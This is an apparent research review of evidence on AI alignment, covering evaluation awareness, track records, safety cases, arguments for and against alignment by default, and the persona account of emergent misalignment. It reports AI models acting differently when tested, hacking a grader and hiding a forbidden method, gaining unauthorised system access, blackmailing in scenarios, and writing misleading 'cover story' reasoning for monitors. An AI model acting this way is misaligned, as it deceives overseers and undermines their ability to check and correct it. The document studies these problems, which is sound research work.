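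A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to whether it recognises that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK government's AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned the possibility unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Counting only unprompted mentions would therefore have made the newer model seem less aware.

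Researchers have tried to detect a model's unspoken awareness of being tested from its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple detectors could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six of the models it examined. But a model might treat a test question as an ordinary request, so this doesn't show that the models recognised the tests. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. None of the three families of methods they used to read its internal activity reliably predicted when the symbol would appear, even though this was meant to be an easy case. The model mostly responded to conspicuous cues, such as the format of exam questions, and used the symbol on only 5% of the prompts in one standard set of harmful requests.

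It is less clear how much awareness changes what models do. Donnelly and colleagues describe one study in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on models' answers, and another in which doing so changed how often models acted covertly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment from November 2026 that found a large effect. Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that tempts models to take an illegitimate shortcut. It took the shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The previous version, Fable 5.1, took it 57% of the time without that sentence and 53% with it.

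peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single task. They fit a model that behaves well when it thinks somebody is testing it. They also fit one that seeks whatever graders reward, because the added sentence hints that the graders care about conduct. They are hard to reconcile with a settled disposition not to cheat, which should have kept the first figure low too.

Anthropic's reviewers connected internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. The figure was between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. cheema calls the extent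 to which a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested "evaluation invariance". This is a better goal than keeping models unaware of tests, since a capable model will probably keep noticing them.

Awareness of being tested can make a model's behaviour worse as well as better. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that models sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests if there seem to be no real consequences. Blackmail by a model in an obviously fictional office may therefore be weak evidence of what the model would do in a real one. People who cite such results as evidence of bad values have to rule out this explanation, just as people who cite good results have to rule out that the model behaved well only because it was being tested.

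Some evaluators have responded by discarding results. Anthropic didn't report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios designed to elicit blackmail, attempted murder and false accusations. The model had often remarked that the scenarios were tests, so the company didn't trust its behaviour to be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025). Kaplan mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment for a similar reason.

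Training away the remarks might leave the awareness in place, so it is not an obvious solution. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing organisation Apollo Research, describes in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* how his group removed examples of test awareness from the data used early in training. Awareness still rose during later training.

If sincere and deceptive models would pass a test equally often, passing it isn't evidence of sincerity or deception, so it gives no reason to conclude that models are secretly misaligned.

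### The argument from track records

Engineers have often managed without knowing intermediate causes, so it may seem unreasonable to ask for them. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics. Mine owners relied on the engines because of their good record, and someone could argue that we should judge AI models the same way.

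A record of good behaviour is evidence, and we can calculate roughly how strong it is. After *n* independent cases without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If a model has handled 3,000 payments without stealing anything, its rate of theft is probably below one in 1,000 payments. To show in this way that the rate is below one in a million, the model would have to handle three million payments without a theft.

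But the calculation assumes that future cases resemble past ones. The record of low-pressure steam engines was a poor guide to the safety of high-pressure boilers. 3,000 payments that a human checked are weak evidence of what a model will do once the checks stop, if it can detect the change. The coin-seeking and right-running agents would have had identical records as long as nobody moved the coin. If we know an intermediate cause, we can use it to work out which changes in conditions matter. Without one, we can rely on a record only where conditions stay much the same, but companies keep giving AI systems new powers and new kinds of work.

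Developers do argue from track records. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. One of its four grounds is experience with earlier models. The others are experience with adversarially designed training processes, an examination of how the company trained the models in question, and tests of their alignment. Four grounds are much better than one if they have different weaknesses. But if a model could recognise tests and behave well in them, that would undermine both the tests of current models and the record of earlier ones, to the extent that the record comes from tests. The report lists evaluation awareness among its limitations, along with the possibility that abilities and dispositions change suddenly with scale.

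Events in the summer of 2026 showed that a good record may not hold under new conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after an outside company's mistake gave them internet access during tests. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online. The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking because the tests were meant to measure their skills. When Anthropic released its next models, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing its greater uncertainty after such incidents.

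### How the standard should vary with the stakes

We don't need the same evidence for a model that sorts holiday photographs as for one that runs a payroll. As a rough rule, it makes sense to give a model a job only if

*p* × *L* < *B*

where *p* is the probability that it has values that would lead to a serious loss, *L* is the size of the loss and *B* is the benefit of using the model. If the loss is ten times the benefit, *p* can be almost one in ten. If it is 10,000 times the benefit, *p* has to be below one in 10,000.

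Suppose again that we start with even odds. To get *p* below one in 10,000, the model has to pass nine tests that each triple the odds, or more than 200 that each multiply them by 1.04. The tests have to be independent, so that a rival that passes one is no more likely to pass the next. This is hard to arrange when the ability to recognise tests could get a model through all of them.

Other high-stakes industries ask for a safety case, which the UK's Ministry of Defence describes as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. The use and environment matter because evidence that is good enough for one job may not be good enough for another.

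In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say they think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. They criticise safety cases in which developers argue, in effect, that a model is safe to release because they couldn't find anything wrong with it at the end. Aircraft engineers also test their engines, for example against bird strikes, but they consider an engine safe mainly because of decisions they made throughout its design, and they keep revising the safety case until the engine goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a company uses the safety case merely to approve what it had already decided to do.

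The comparison with aircraft engineering supports the demand for intermediate causes, but also shows why AI developers rely so heavily on final tests. An aircraft engineer can calculate how much stress a blade will bear, but nobody can yet calculate what a change in training data will do to a model's honesty. Careful decisions during training are still worthwhile, but they can't provide as much confidence as the engineer's calculations until researchers better understand their effects.

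Outsiders can at least check the arguments that developers make. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, METR gave a rating of "Uncertain" for its agreement with the claim that the model couldn't hide misaligned goals, and its main concern about the alignment assessment was evaluation awareness.

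A company can also reduce the stakes instead of gathering more evidence about values. If a person has to approve every large payment, a payroll model with bad values can do less damage, so the company can accept a higher *p*. If the company later removes the approval step to save money, the evidence that justified using the model will no longer be enough.

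## What causes do arguments for and against alignment by default name?

Alignment by default is the view that ordinary training methods will probably produce aligned systems without a special breakthrough. Some arguments for and against it describe a process that researchers could test. Others rely on the number of possible goals, a comparison with evolution or the good behaviour of today's models, and people on both sides have sometimes used a label instead of explaining the cause.

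### A concept of values that training might point to

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) asks what will happen if developers keep enlarging neural networks and using whatever seems to work. He gives about a 10% chance that the result will be aligned, but he explains how it could happen more clearly than most optimists do.

He starts with a system that only learns to predict the world. Such a system needs information about what people want, because people's wants affect what happens. But that information isn't enough if no particular part of the system stands for what people want. For example, a simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about its trees, but no particular part of it stands for "tree". In neural networks, however, researchers often find that a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, responds to trees.

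Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about a thing that matters far away from it. The exact position of a molecule in the trunk makes no difference to anything across the valley. A network with limited capacity predicts better if it keeps the summary and drops the molecular detail. Wentworth thinks human values are part of the natural summary of a human, much as a branching pattern is part of the summary of a tree. He puts the chance that networks will form a simple internal concept of human values at about 70%.

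Developers then train the network on feedback about what people want. The feedback is always imperfect, since it records what the raters approved of. A network that already has a concept of human values can score well by using it. But if the feedback is too precise, the network can score even better by learning the raters' mistakes. The data therefore have to be good enough to pick out the concept but too noisy to reveal the raters' mistakes, and Wentworth admits that there may be no data that meet both conditions. He gives this step a 10–20% chance if the first one succeeds. Multiplying by the first step's probability of 0.7 gives 7–14%, which agrees with his overall figure.

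The argument gives a cause for each step and predicts, surprisingly, that beyond some point more feedback will make a model's values worse. Researchers could test this by using raters with a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, and checking whether the model learns the bias only when it gets a lot of data. The weakest step is the move from having a concept of human values to acting on it. Wentworth writes that here "we cross our fingers and hope", which at least acknowledges the gap. He also expects that if developers keep whichever systems seem to behave well, they may select systems that are good at appearing to behave well.

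### Norms absorbed from human writing

The Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) is more confident, and attributes more of the aligned behaviour to pre-training. To predict the next words of an apology or an accusation, a model has to represent what people expect of each other. The essay calls this a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do and what counts as reasonable. Post-training then makes some of this behaviour more likely, but doesn't have to create it. On this account, we should expect language models to be at least partly aligned.

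The essay names two observations that would refute it. One is that a prompt's framing makes no difference to how human-like a base model's behaviour is. The other is that developers can align a system trained without human data as easily as they can align a language model. It is good that the essay specifies what would refute it, but both observations test only whether pre-training on human text contributes something. If models had learned a great deal about human norms and used that knowledge to swindle people, neither observation would occur, so the essay would not be refuted.

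The essay itself raises a similar objection, that playing saints and villains equally well does not make an actor a saint. It replies that a model that can play the whole range of characters has what post-training needs to work on. That is plausible, but it leaves open which character the model will play after post-training.

The account also risks fitting any behaviour. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos attacked a program that was grading its work. In rare cases, it found an answer by a forbidden method and then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection. The essay compares such conduct to that of a desperate professional. But people have also committed blackmail, murder and coups. If models inherit their good behaviour from human norms and their bad behaviour from human failings, only behaviour unlike anything people do would count against the theory.

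Two experiments that the essay cites are more informative. In one, Anthropic found internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions and that seemed to come largely from pre-training. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model blackmail people more often in a test. That pattern is an intermediate cause that researchers can measure and change. In the other, base models were better than post-trained ones at predicting human choices in repeated games, by nearly ten to one. People in such games retaliate as well as cooperate, so this result supports the claim that models inherit human behaviour in general, both good and bad.

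The essay also predicts that better pre-training should by itself improve alignment somewhat, if larger models learn human norms better. Researchers could test this by giving base models of several sizes identical post-training and comparing how aligned they are.

### The order in which a model learns things

The Cosmos Institute also mentions a narrower argument about deceptive alignment, in which a model has a goal its developers didn't intend and behaves well during training so that it can pursue that goal later. Some who accept the argument put the chance of deceptive alignment below 1% for the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society.

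To deceive its trainers in this way, a model needs four things:

- a goal concerning the outside world
- enough concern for the future to make waiting worthwhile
- an understanding of what the trainers want
- an awareness that it is in training and that its behaviour will affect how training changes it.

Pre-training teaches a model a lot about what people want while giving it little reason to care about the distant future. If the model understands the intended goal before it has long-term goals of its own, later training can attach its motivation directly to the intended goal. The dangerous order, in which a long-term goal comes first, is supposed to be very unlikely.

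The argument relies on gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, which changes each weight in whichever direction slightly improves the score. For illustration, let the benefit of deception to the score be *a* × *g*, where *a* is the model's awareness of training and *g* is how far ahead its goals reach. If both are zero, a small increase in only one adds no benefit, because the product is still zero. The benefit of deception therefore won't cause gradient descent to increase either.

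But either could increase for another reason, and training would then start to favour the other. The two weights in the toy network of Nam and colleagues sped up each other's growth in much the same way. Current models often recognise tests, and developers have commercial reasons to train models on longer and longer tasks. Defenders of the argument reply that a slightly longer-term goal isn't enough. They say deception helps a model only if its goal extends past the end of training, and by the time its goal extends that far, the model should have learned the right one.

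This reply assumes that whenever the wrong goal leads to different behaviour, the graders notice and reward the right behaviour. If a grader prefers a convincing lie, training will strengthen the wrong goal. The argument also sets aside models that just seek high scores, so even if it is sound, the 1% isn't an estimate of how likely serious misalignment is. Still, it describes a process and predicts an order of events, so researchers could test it by teaching some models long-term goals before teaching them what people want. If the argument is right, those models should turn out more deceptive than models taught in the usual order.

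### Possible goals and probable ones

Pessimists often begin with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The thesis is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence guarantees kindness. But it only covers which combinations are possible, and doesn't describe a process that would make a bad one likely. It therefore doesn't predict how often catastrophes will happen, so the Cosmos Institute is wrong to count the lack of catastrophes so far against applying it to language models.

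Counting arguments are meant to show that an outcome is probable, not just possible. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, quote one from Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming, which is roughly the same thing as deceptive alignment. According to this argument, a model that sincerely does what its trainers reward needs fairly specific goals, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to behave well until it is safe to stop. There are therefore more possible schemers than sincere models, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version, in which the many ways of becoming a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously.

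Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn to add. One network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, out of 100 million possible pairs. Nearly all the functions that fit those examples give arbitrary answers to every other pair. There are 19,999 possible sums, so a function picked at random from those that fit would get about one new problem in 20,000 right, and real networks do much better than that.

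Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately made networks that fail in this way by rewarding them for doing badly on examples outside the training set. These networks were almost perfect on the training examples but got less than 53% of new ones right, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training produced a network that got 98.5% right, even though the bad networks were close by in the space of possible weights.

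Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to prefer one. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random straight line between two points on a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on that circle.

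| How we choose the line | Chance that it is longer |
|---|---|
| Join two random points on the edge | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point on a radius and draw the line through it at right angles | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle as the middle of the line | 1/4 |

Each method treats the possibilities equally, but each uses a different set of possibilities. The term "random goal" is just as unclear until someone describes the process that selects the goal.

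### Counting networks instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. A network can carry out a simple rule in a huge number of ways, just as a programmer can add any number of comments to a short program without changing what it does.

As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 binary digits describe a network completely. If a rule for addition takes 100 of them, the other 900 can vary freely, so 2^900 networks contain the rule. If memorising the examples takes 600 digits, only 2^400 networks memorise them. Networks that can add then outnumber those that memorise by 2^500 to one. This counting argument therefore predicts that networks will learn to add, so the comparison with addition doesn't refute it.

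Hubinger is right about this, but his reply changes the question to whether schemers are simple. One reader pointed out that a program with an arbitrary goal can be shorter than one with the goal of being helpful, because nobody has to specify the arbitrary goal. The reader also noted that scheming takes extra computation, since a schemer has to track both the truth and the story it tells. Belrose and Pope add that neural networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little. A schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically at a subtle sign that it was safe to do so.

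These are claims about what training favours, and experiments can bear on them. Hubinger says that he has no airtight proof that deception is likely in neural networks. Belrose and Pope don't have one that it is unlikely either. A simple formula shows what is missing:

odds of a bad goal = (bad networks / good networks) × (chance of training finding each bad one / each good one)

Suppose bad networks outnumber good ones by a million to one, but training is ten million times as likely to find any particular good one as any particular bad one. The odds are then ten to one in favour of a good network. Counting the networks gives only the first of these ratios. *Counting arguments in AI safety* compares this to biology, where most of the possible strings of DNA that would produce an animal as clever as a mouse wouldn't give it legs, but natural selection favours legs anyway.

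The claim that misalignment will emerge because most goals are bad is therefore as incomplete as the claim that good values will emerge from human text. Both leave out how training selects among possible goals. The count still has some value, because if we knew nothing about the second fraction, it would be reckless to assume that it was small enough to keep us safe.

Belrose and Pope leave out the same thing when they claim that deep learning favours networks that generalise "the way humans want", because otherwise it wouldn't be economically useful. A reader objected that the training algorithm's biases have nothing to do with what humans want. People have learned to guess how networks will generalise, and they collect more data when they don't like the result. That works when they can see the failure. Belrose and Pope also put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%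 or less. Rebutting an argument for scheming doesn't justify so low a figure, and they only briefly describe their positive reasons for thinking scheming is unlikely.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares predicts that some AI system will eventually become competent far outside its training, in fields such as physics and bioengineering, and will stop behaving well as this happens. He calls this the "sharp left turn". His argument doesn't rely on a count.

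His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and this produced appetites for food and sex. When humans became clever enough to understand reproduction, they invented condoms instead of making it their aim. Similarly, an AI that behaved well in training might not keep to its developers' aims once it became much more capable.

Soares proposes a cause as well as an analogy. In his account, many kinds of training teach the same lessons about reasoning and planning, so different systems converge on good thinking. A system's aim is a "free parameter", and nothing comparable pulls it towards what the developers want. Whatever its aim, a capable system also has a reason to avoid being shut down, which works against any restraint it learned in training.

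Yudkowsky explains the difference by saying that reality "hits back" at wrong beliefs. A bridge built on a wrong belief about steel may fall down, while a goal that the developers didn't intend causes no such failure.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), a post written at the research company Goodfire AI, proposes two mechanisms for this. The first is that general ability improves almost any training score, even when the training contains mistakes. Cheating on a hard test may make a model cleverer. Good values don't have this advantage and can even lower the score, for example when a sincere model doesn't tell the graders what they most want to hear.

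The second cause is that capable systems correct their own mistakes. If training leaves a model with the false belief that the answers to problems about logarithms nearly always begin with a 2, its calculations will sooner or later fail and it will find the error. But if training leaves it with a desire to make people psychologically dependent on it, no failed calculation will show that the desire is wrong. The model may notice the desire, but whether it tries to remove it depends on its other desires.

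This is a causal claim, and researchers could test it by planting a false belief and a bad desire in a model, then training it on long tasks unrelated to either. If the argument is right, the false belief should fade and the desire should remain. If both faded, perhaps because the desire conflicted with better values the model already had, the argument would be much weaker.

Quintin Pope, a critic of the counting argument, attacked the evolutionary analogy in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023). He argued that human abilities grew suddenly for reasons specific to evolution. According to *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (Byrnes, 2025), Pope's main point is that humans began to pass on far more knowledge than other animals could. Language models already learn from an enormous store of human knowledge, so we shouldn't expect them to make the same leap.

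Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training but thinks Pope leaves out part of what makes progress possible. People also judge which ideas make sense and build on those. An AI that could do all of this without human help would keep creating situations its developers had never considered. Byrnes imagines a designer who gave humans a taste for sweet food in Africa 100,000 years ago and returns to find ice cream. The taste is the same, but people have invented new ways to satisfy it. This improves on the original analogy because it helps us predict when trouble will arise, which is when an AI invents new options faster than people can form opinions about them. It also implies that close supervision should help, at least while people can keep up.

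### Does judging generalise further than doing?

*Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (Beren Millidge, 2024) defends the opposite view. Judging an outcome is usually easier than producing it, and the reward models that developers use to score a language model's answers are often much smaller than the model. Byrnes gives the example that he doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is certainly against making one. An AI could likewise learn human preferences about things that nobody can do yet.

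Millidge gives a good reason to expect a model's judgement to extend to new situations. Soares can accept that a powerful AI will know what people would think of its plans, but he denies that this knowledge will determine what it does. Their claims about how far alignment generalises are therefore partly about different things. The same distinction appears in Wentworth's argument, between having a concept of human values and being motivated by it.

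The sharp left turn is also hard to test. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. Soares anticipated this objection, writing that a model's skill at answering moral questions is little evidence either way, and that people who doubted him might go on doubting until it was too late. But good behaviour at this stage supports neither side if both he and the optimists expect it.

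He says that he could change his mind if he understood intelligence better or saw AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he can't say in advance which levels. *Sharp Left Turn*, a defence of his view, argues that his view describes specific dynamics that many readers have missed. It does, and researchers can test some of those dynamics separately, as with the false belief and the unwanted desire, but the timing of the turn remains a guess.

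### Good behaviour now, and models that nobody outside has seen

In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso writes that models learn about good and bad in pre-training and that later training quickly pushes them into "the good attractor". Soares also uses the idea of an attractor but reaches the opposite conclusion, saying that there is no such attractor for values.

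In mathematics, an attractor is a state to which a system returns after a small disturbance, as a marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom when nudged. If alignment is an attractor and researchers made an aligned model slightly dishonest, ordinary further training should make it honest again, even without examples that target dishonesty. Garriga-Alonso cites no such experiment. Until someone runs one, "attractor" describes the result he expects without explaining it.

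Garriga-Alonso's evidence comes mostly from how existing models behave. In one test, a model acting as a stock trader used an illegal tip after its colleagues pressured it. The rate of misconduct fell to nearly 0% when the instructions strongly discouraged such trades and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged them. He concludes that the model was trying to do what its bosses wanted. He also cites an experiment by Cundy and Gleave, who used a lie detector based on a model's internal activity to score its answers during RL. Lying fell from 25% to 5%. He has also seen much less cheating for reward than he expected.

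All this is evidence that training works reasonably well on current models. It is weaker evidence that good values will persist, because a model that follows any instructions it gets would behave the same way in the trading test.

Garriga-Alonso recognises that current models may behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He replies that they are also too weak to hide their plans, and that nobody has seen them plan a takeover in their written reasoning. This reply was sensible, but it depends on the written reasoning being honest and reasonably complete. By late 2026, there were reports that the reasoning sometimes wasn't.

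*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written misleading "cover story" versions of it for human monitors. Many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

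OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back.

The report doesn't contradict what Garriga-Alonso observed, since he was writing about earlier models. But it weakens the inference from good behaviour in public models to what training produces by default. Suppose a company trains ten models, finds four hard to control, and releases the other six. The public will see only well-behaved models, although training went wrong four times in ten. Released models therefore reveal less about training when companies choose more carefully what to release.

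The report is much weaker evidence about the goals of the unreleased models. The sources are anonymous, and Mills gives no failure rates and few details of the tests. A model might be hard to contain because it has a hidden long-term goal, because it will break any rule to finish its task, or because it has become skilled enough to get past the barriers around it. Soares would expect a leap in ability to come with a loss of control, and Mills does describe leaps in mathematics and cybersecurity, but other explanations also predict that the two would occur together.

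Mills herself points to reinforcement learning as a cause of misalignment. It rewards models for passing tests, and more capable models are better at passing them by cheating, including by getting around safety measures. Unlike the claim that "misalignment will emerge", this explanation identifies a process, and changing that process should change the result. If rewards for cheating are the main cause, models should become much easier to control once developers find and remove those rewards. If Soares is right, removing them will help much less, because a capable system with the wrong aim will still have a reason to resist control. Anthropic and OpenAI have the models needed to test this.

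## Does the persona account explain how values generalise?

The persona account explains part of how values generalise. It holds that training changes a model's values by changing which persona the model plays. A persona is a character, with traits and goals, that a language model can simulate in text. Researchers have found quantities inside networks that behave roughly as the account requires, so it is more than a label. But it predicts the direction of a change in behaviour better than the size, and nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour comes from a persona.

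### Two claims and a rule

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) named the account in *The Persona Selection Model*, though they credit the idea to several earlier writers. They claim that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, because it can't predict what people in a text will do without some model of what those people want and believe. Their example is a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague for a reference, not knowing that he wants the same job. They also claim that post-training then refines one character, which they call the Assistant, and that users mainly deal with this character.

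The persona account predicts that training a model to give answer *y* to input *x* will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say *y* in reply to *x*. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then said that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. Someone who uses those names is more likely than most to be living in the nineteenth century.

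The rule treats each training example as evidence about the Assistant, so we can write it as an application of Bayes' rule:

P(character | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(character) × P(*y* | *x*, character)

Suppose the Assistant could be one of only three characters, and developers train the model on one answer that contains a security flaw nobody asked for. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Character | Probability before | Chance of inserting the flaw unasked | Product | Probability after |
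|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.05 |
| Careless | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.0035 | 0.18 |
| Malicious | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.0150 | 0.77 |

The products add up to 0.0194, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The malicious character started as the least likely and is now the most likely, because it had by far the highest probability of writing the flaw. If the Assistant is malicious, we should expect it to give bad answers about medicine and money too, even though the training example was about code.

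Now suppose the user had asked for flawed code, perhaps to teach a class about security, and all three characters would have complied with probability 0.9. Each starting probability is multiplied by the same number, so the probabilities stay at 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The model has learned from the same code, but the code is no longer evidence about which character wrote it.

The calculation is more useful for working out which way a model will change than how much. It implies that a second unrequested flaw would raise the probability of malice to 0.98, and that thousands would leave almost no other possibility. But real models trained on thousands of flawed programs still answer most questions normally. Marks and colleagues themselves think it is too strong to say that fine-tuning simply performs Bayesian updating on a predictive model.

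### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is the main evidence for the account. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) describes the flaws as things like far too generous file permissions, which the answers did not mention. Betley's group then asked the model questions unrelated to code.

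The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives 20% for eight questions the researchers had selected and 6% for 48 they had registered in advance. The rate also depended on the model. Drake and Eberstadt report about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. When Betley's group presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared, as it did in the calculation.

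Training on bad advice unrelated to code can also cause misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight sets of advice caused more misalignment than the insecure code, while good advice in the same fields caused none. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three more models with 168 questions outside their training topics. The misalignment rates were 26.8% after bad medical advice, 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad advice about sports.

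Wang and colleagues also saw the effect when they used RL to reward reasoning models for wrong answers without showing them any examples. A score contains much less information than a written answer, so they suspect that training drew on something already in the model. Some of these models mentioned other characters in their written reasoning, including a "bad boy persona".

The results for reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in a task's scoring) are less uniform. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. It gave no misaligned answers on their main test, which looked for malice and encouragement of crime, but it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. This fits the persona account fairly well, since a person who cheats in exams is more likely than others to lie about it but not much more likely to be malicious. However,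 Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on another group's collection of reward hacks on harmless tasks, and it became broadly misaligned. A proponent of the account can explain either result by saying that the two kinds of cheating suggest different characters, but it would have been hard to predict which kind would do more harm.

### Asking for the bad behaviour in advance

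Inoculation prompting is a way to train a model on bad examples while limiting what it learns from them. The training examples include an added instruction to show the unwanted trait, and developers leave that instruction out when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues first tested this on harmless habits. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example, the model later answered other questions in English, though often still in capitals.

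They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The models gave far fewer misaligned answers once the instruction was removed, but they still showed the narrow behaviour in the data, such as writing insecure code. An instruction saying that the model's code often contained subtle errors also worked, but a nearly identical one that didn't mention errors failed.

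Marks and colleagues compare inoculation to having a child play a bully in a school play. Praising the performance teaches the child to act, whereas praising real bullying teaches the child to bully. The comparison is apt, but the Spanish experiment suggests that the effect isn't about character, since answering in Spanish doesn't require being a particular sort of person. Tan and colleagues offer a more general explanation. When an instruction already makes an answer likely, training changes the model less, so less of the trait ends up in its default behaviour. Inoculation is therefore good evidence that models learn less from what the prompt already accounts for, but it supports the persona account only to the extent that what the prompt accounts for is a character.

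Inoculation is also imperfect. At test time, an instruction about writing code that didn't ask for misbehaviour could still bring out the broad misbehaviour in inoculated models. Tan and colleagues found this surprising, and the persona account doesn't obviously explain it.

### Characters inside the network

A persona is an intermediate cause rather than just a label if researchers can find something in the network that corresponds to it, show that it was there before the narrow training, and change the behaviour by changing it.

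Wang and colleagues looked for this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity while the model read pre-training text. Of the 2.1 million features, they picked the thousand whose activity had risen most in the misaligned models and tested which of them affected behaviour. The feature with the strongest effect, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the activity of ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better.

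This feature also gave an early warning, because its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, whereas misaligned answers didn't appear until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. It is a better candidate than most for the kind of coarse-grained variable that Krakauer and colleagues require.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) uses a simpler method. The researchers compute a "persona vector" for a trait by subtracting the model's average activity when it doesn't show the trait from its average activity when it does. Adding the sycophancy vector makes the model flatter people, and adding the evil vector makes it talk about unethical acts. The researchers tested this on two fairly small models.

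Anthropic's researchers used these vectors to keep a model from becoming evil. They added the evil vector throughout training on bad data and removed it afterwards. They think the added vector already supplies the change that would help the model fit the data, so training doesn't have to build that change into the weights. Inoculation prompting seems to work in a similar way, using words instead of a vector.

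In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped characters more generally. They had three models play 275 roles and recorded the average internal activity for each role. The roles differed most in how closely they resembled the models' usual assistant. Evaluators and analysts were among the most similar, and bards and ghosts were among the least. The researchers then calculated the direction from the average role to the ordinary Assistant and called it the Assistant axis.

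Adding this direction to base models, which had never been trained as assistants, made them more likely to describe themselves as therapists or consultants and as friendly or helpful. This suggests that post-training builds the Assistant largely out of characters from human text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed such directions through pre-training and found that they form mostly at an early stage.

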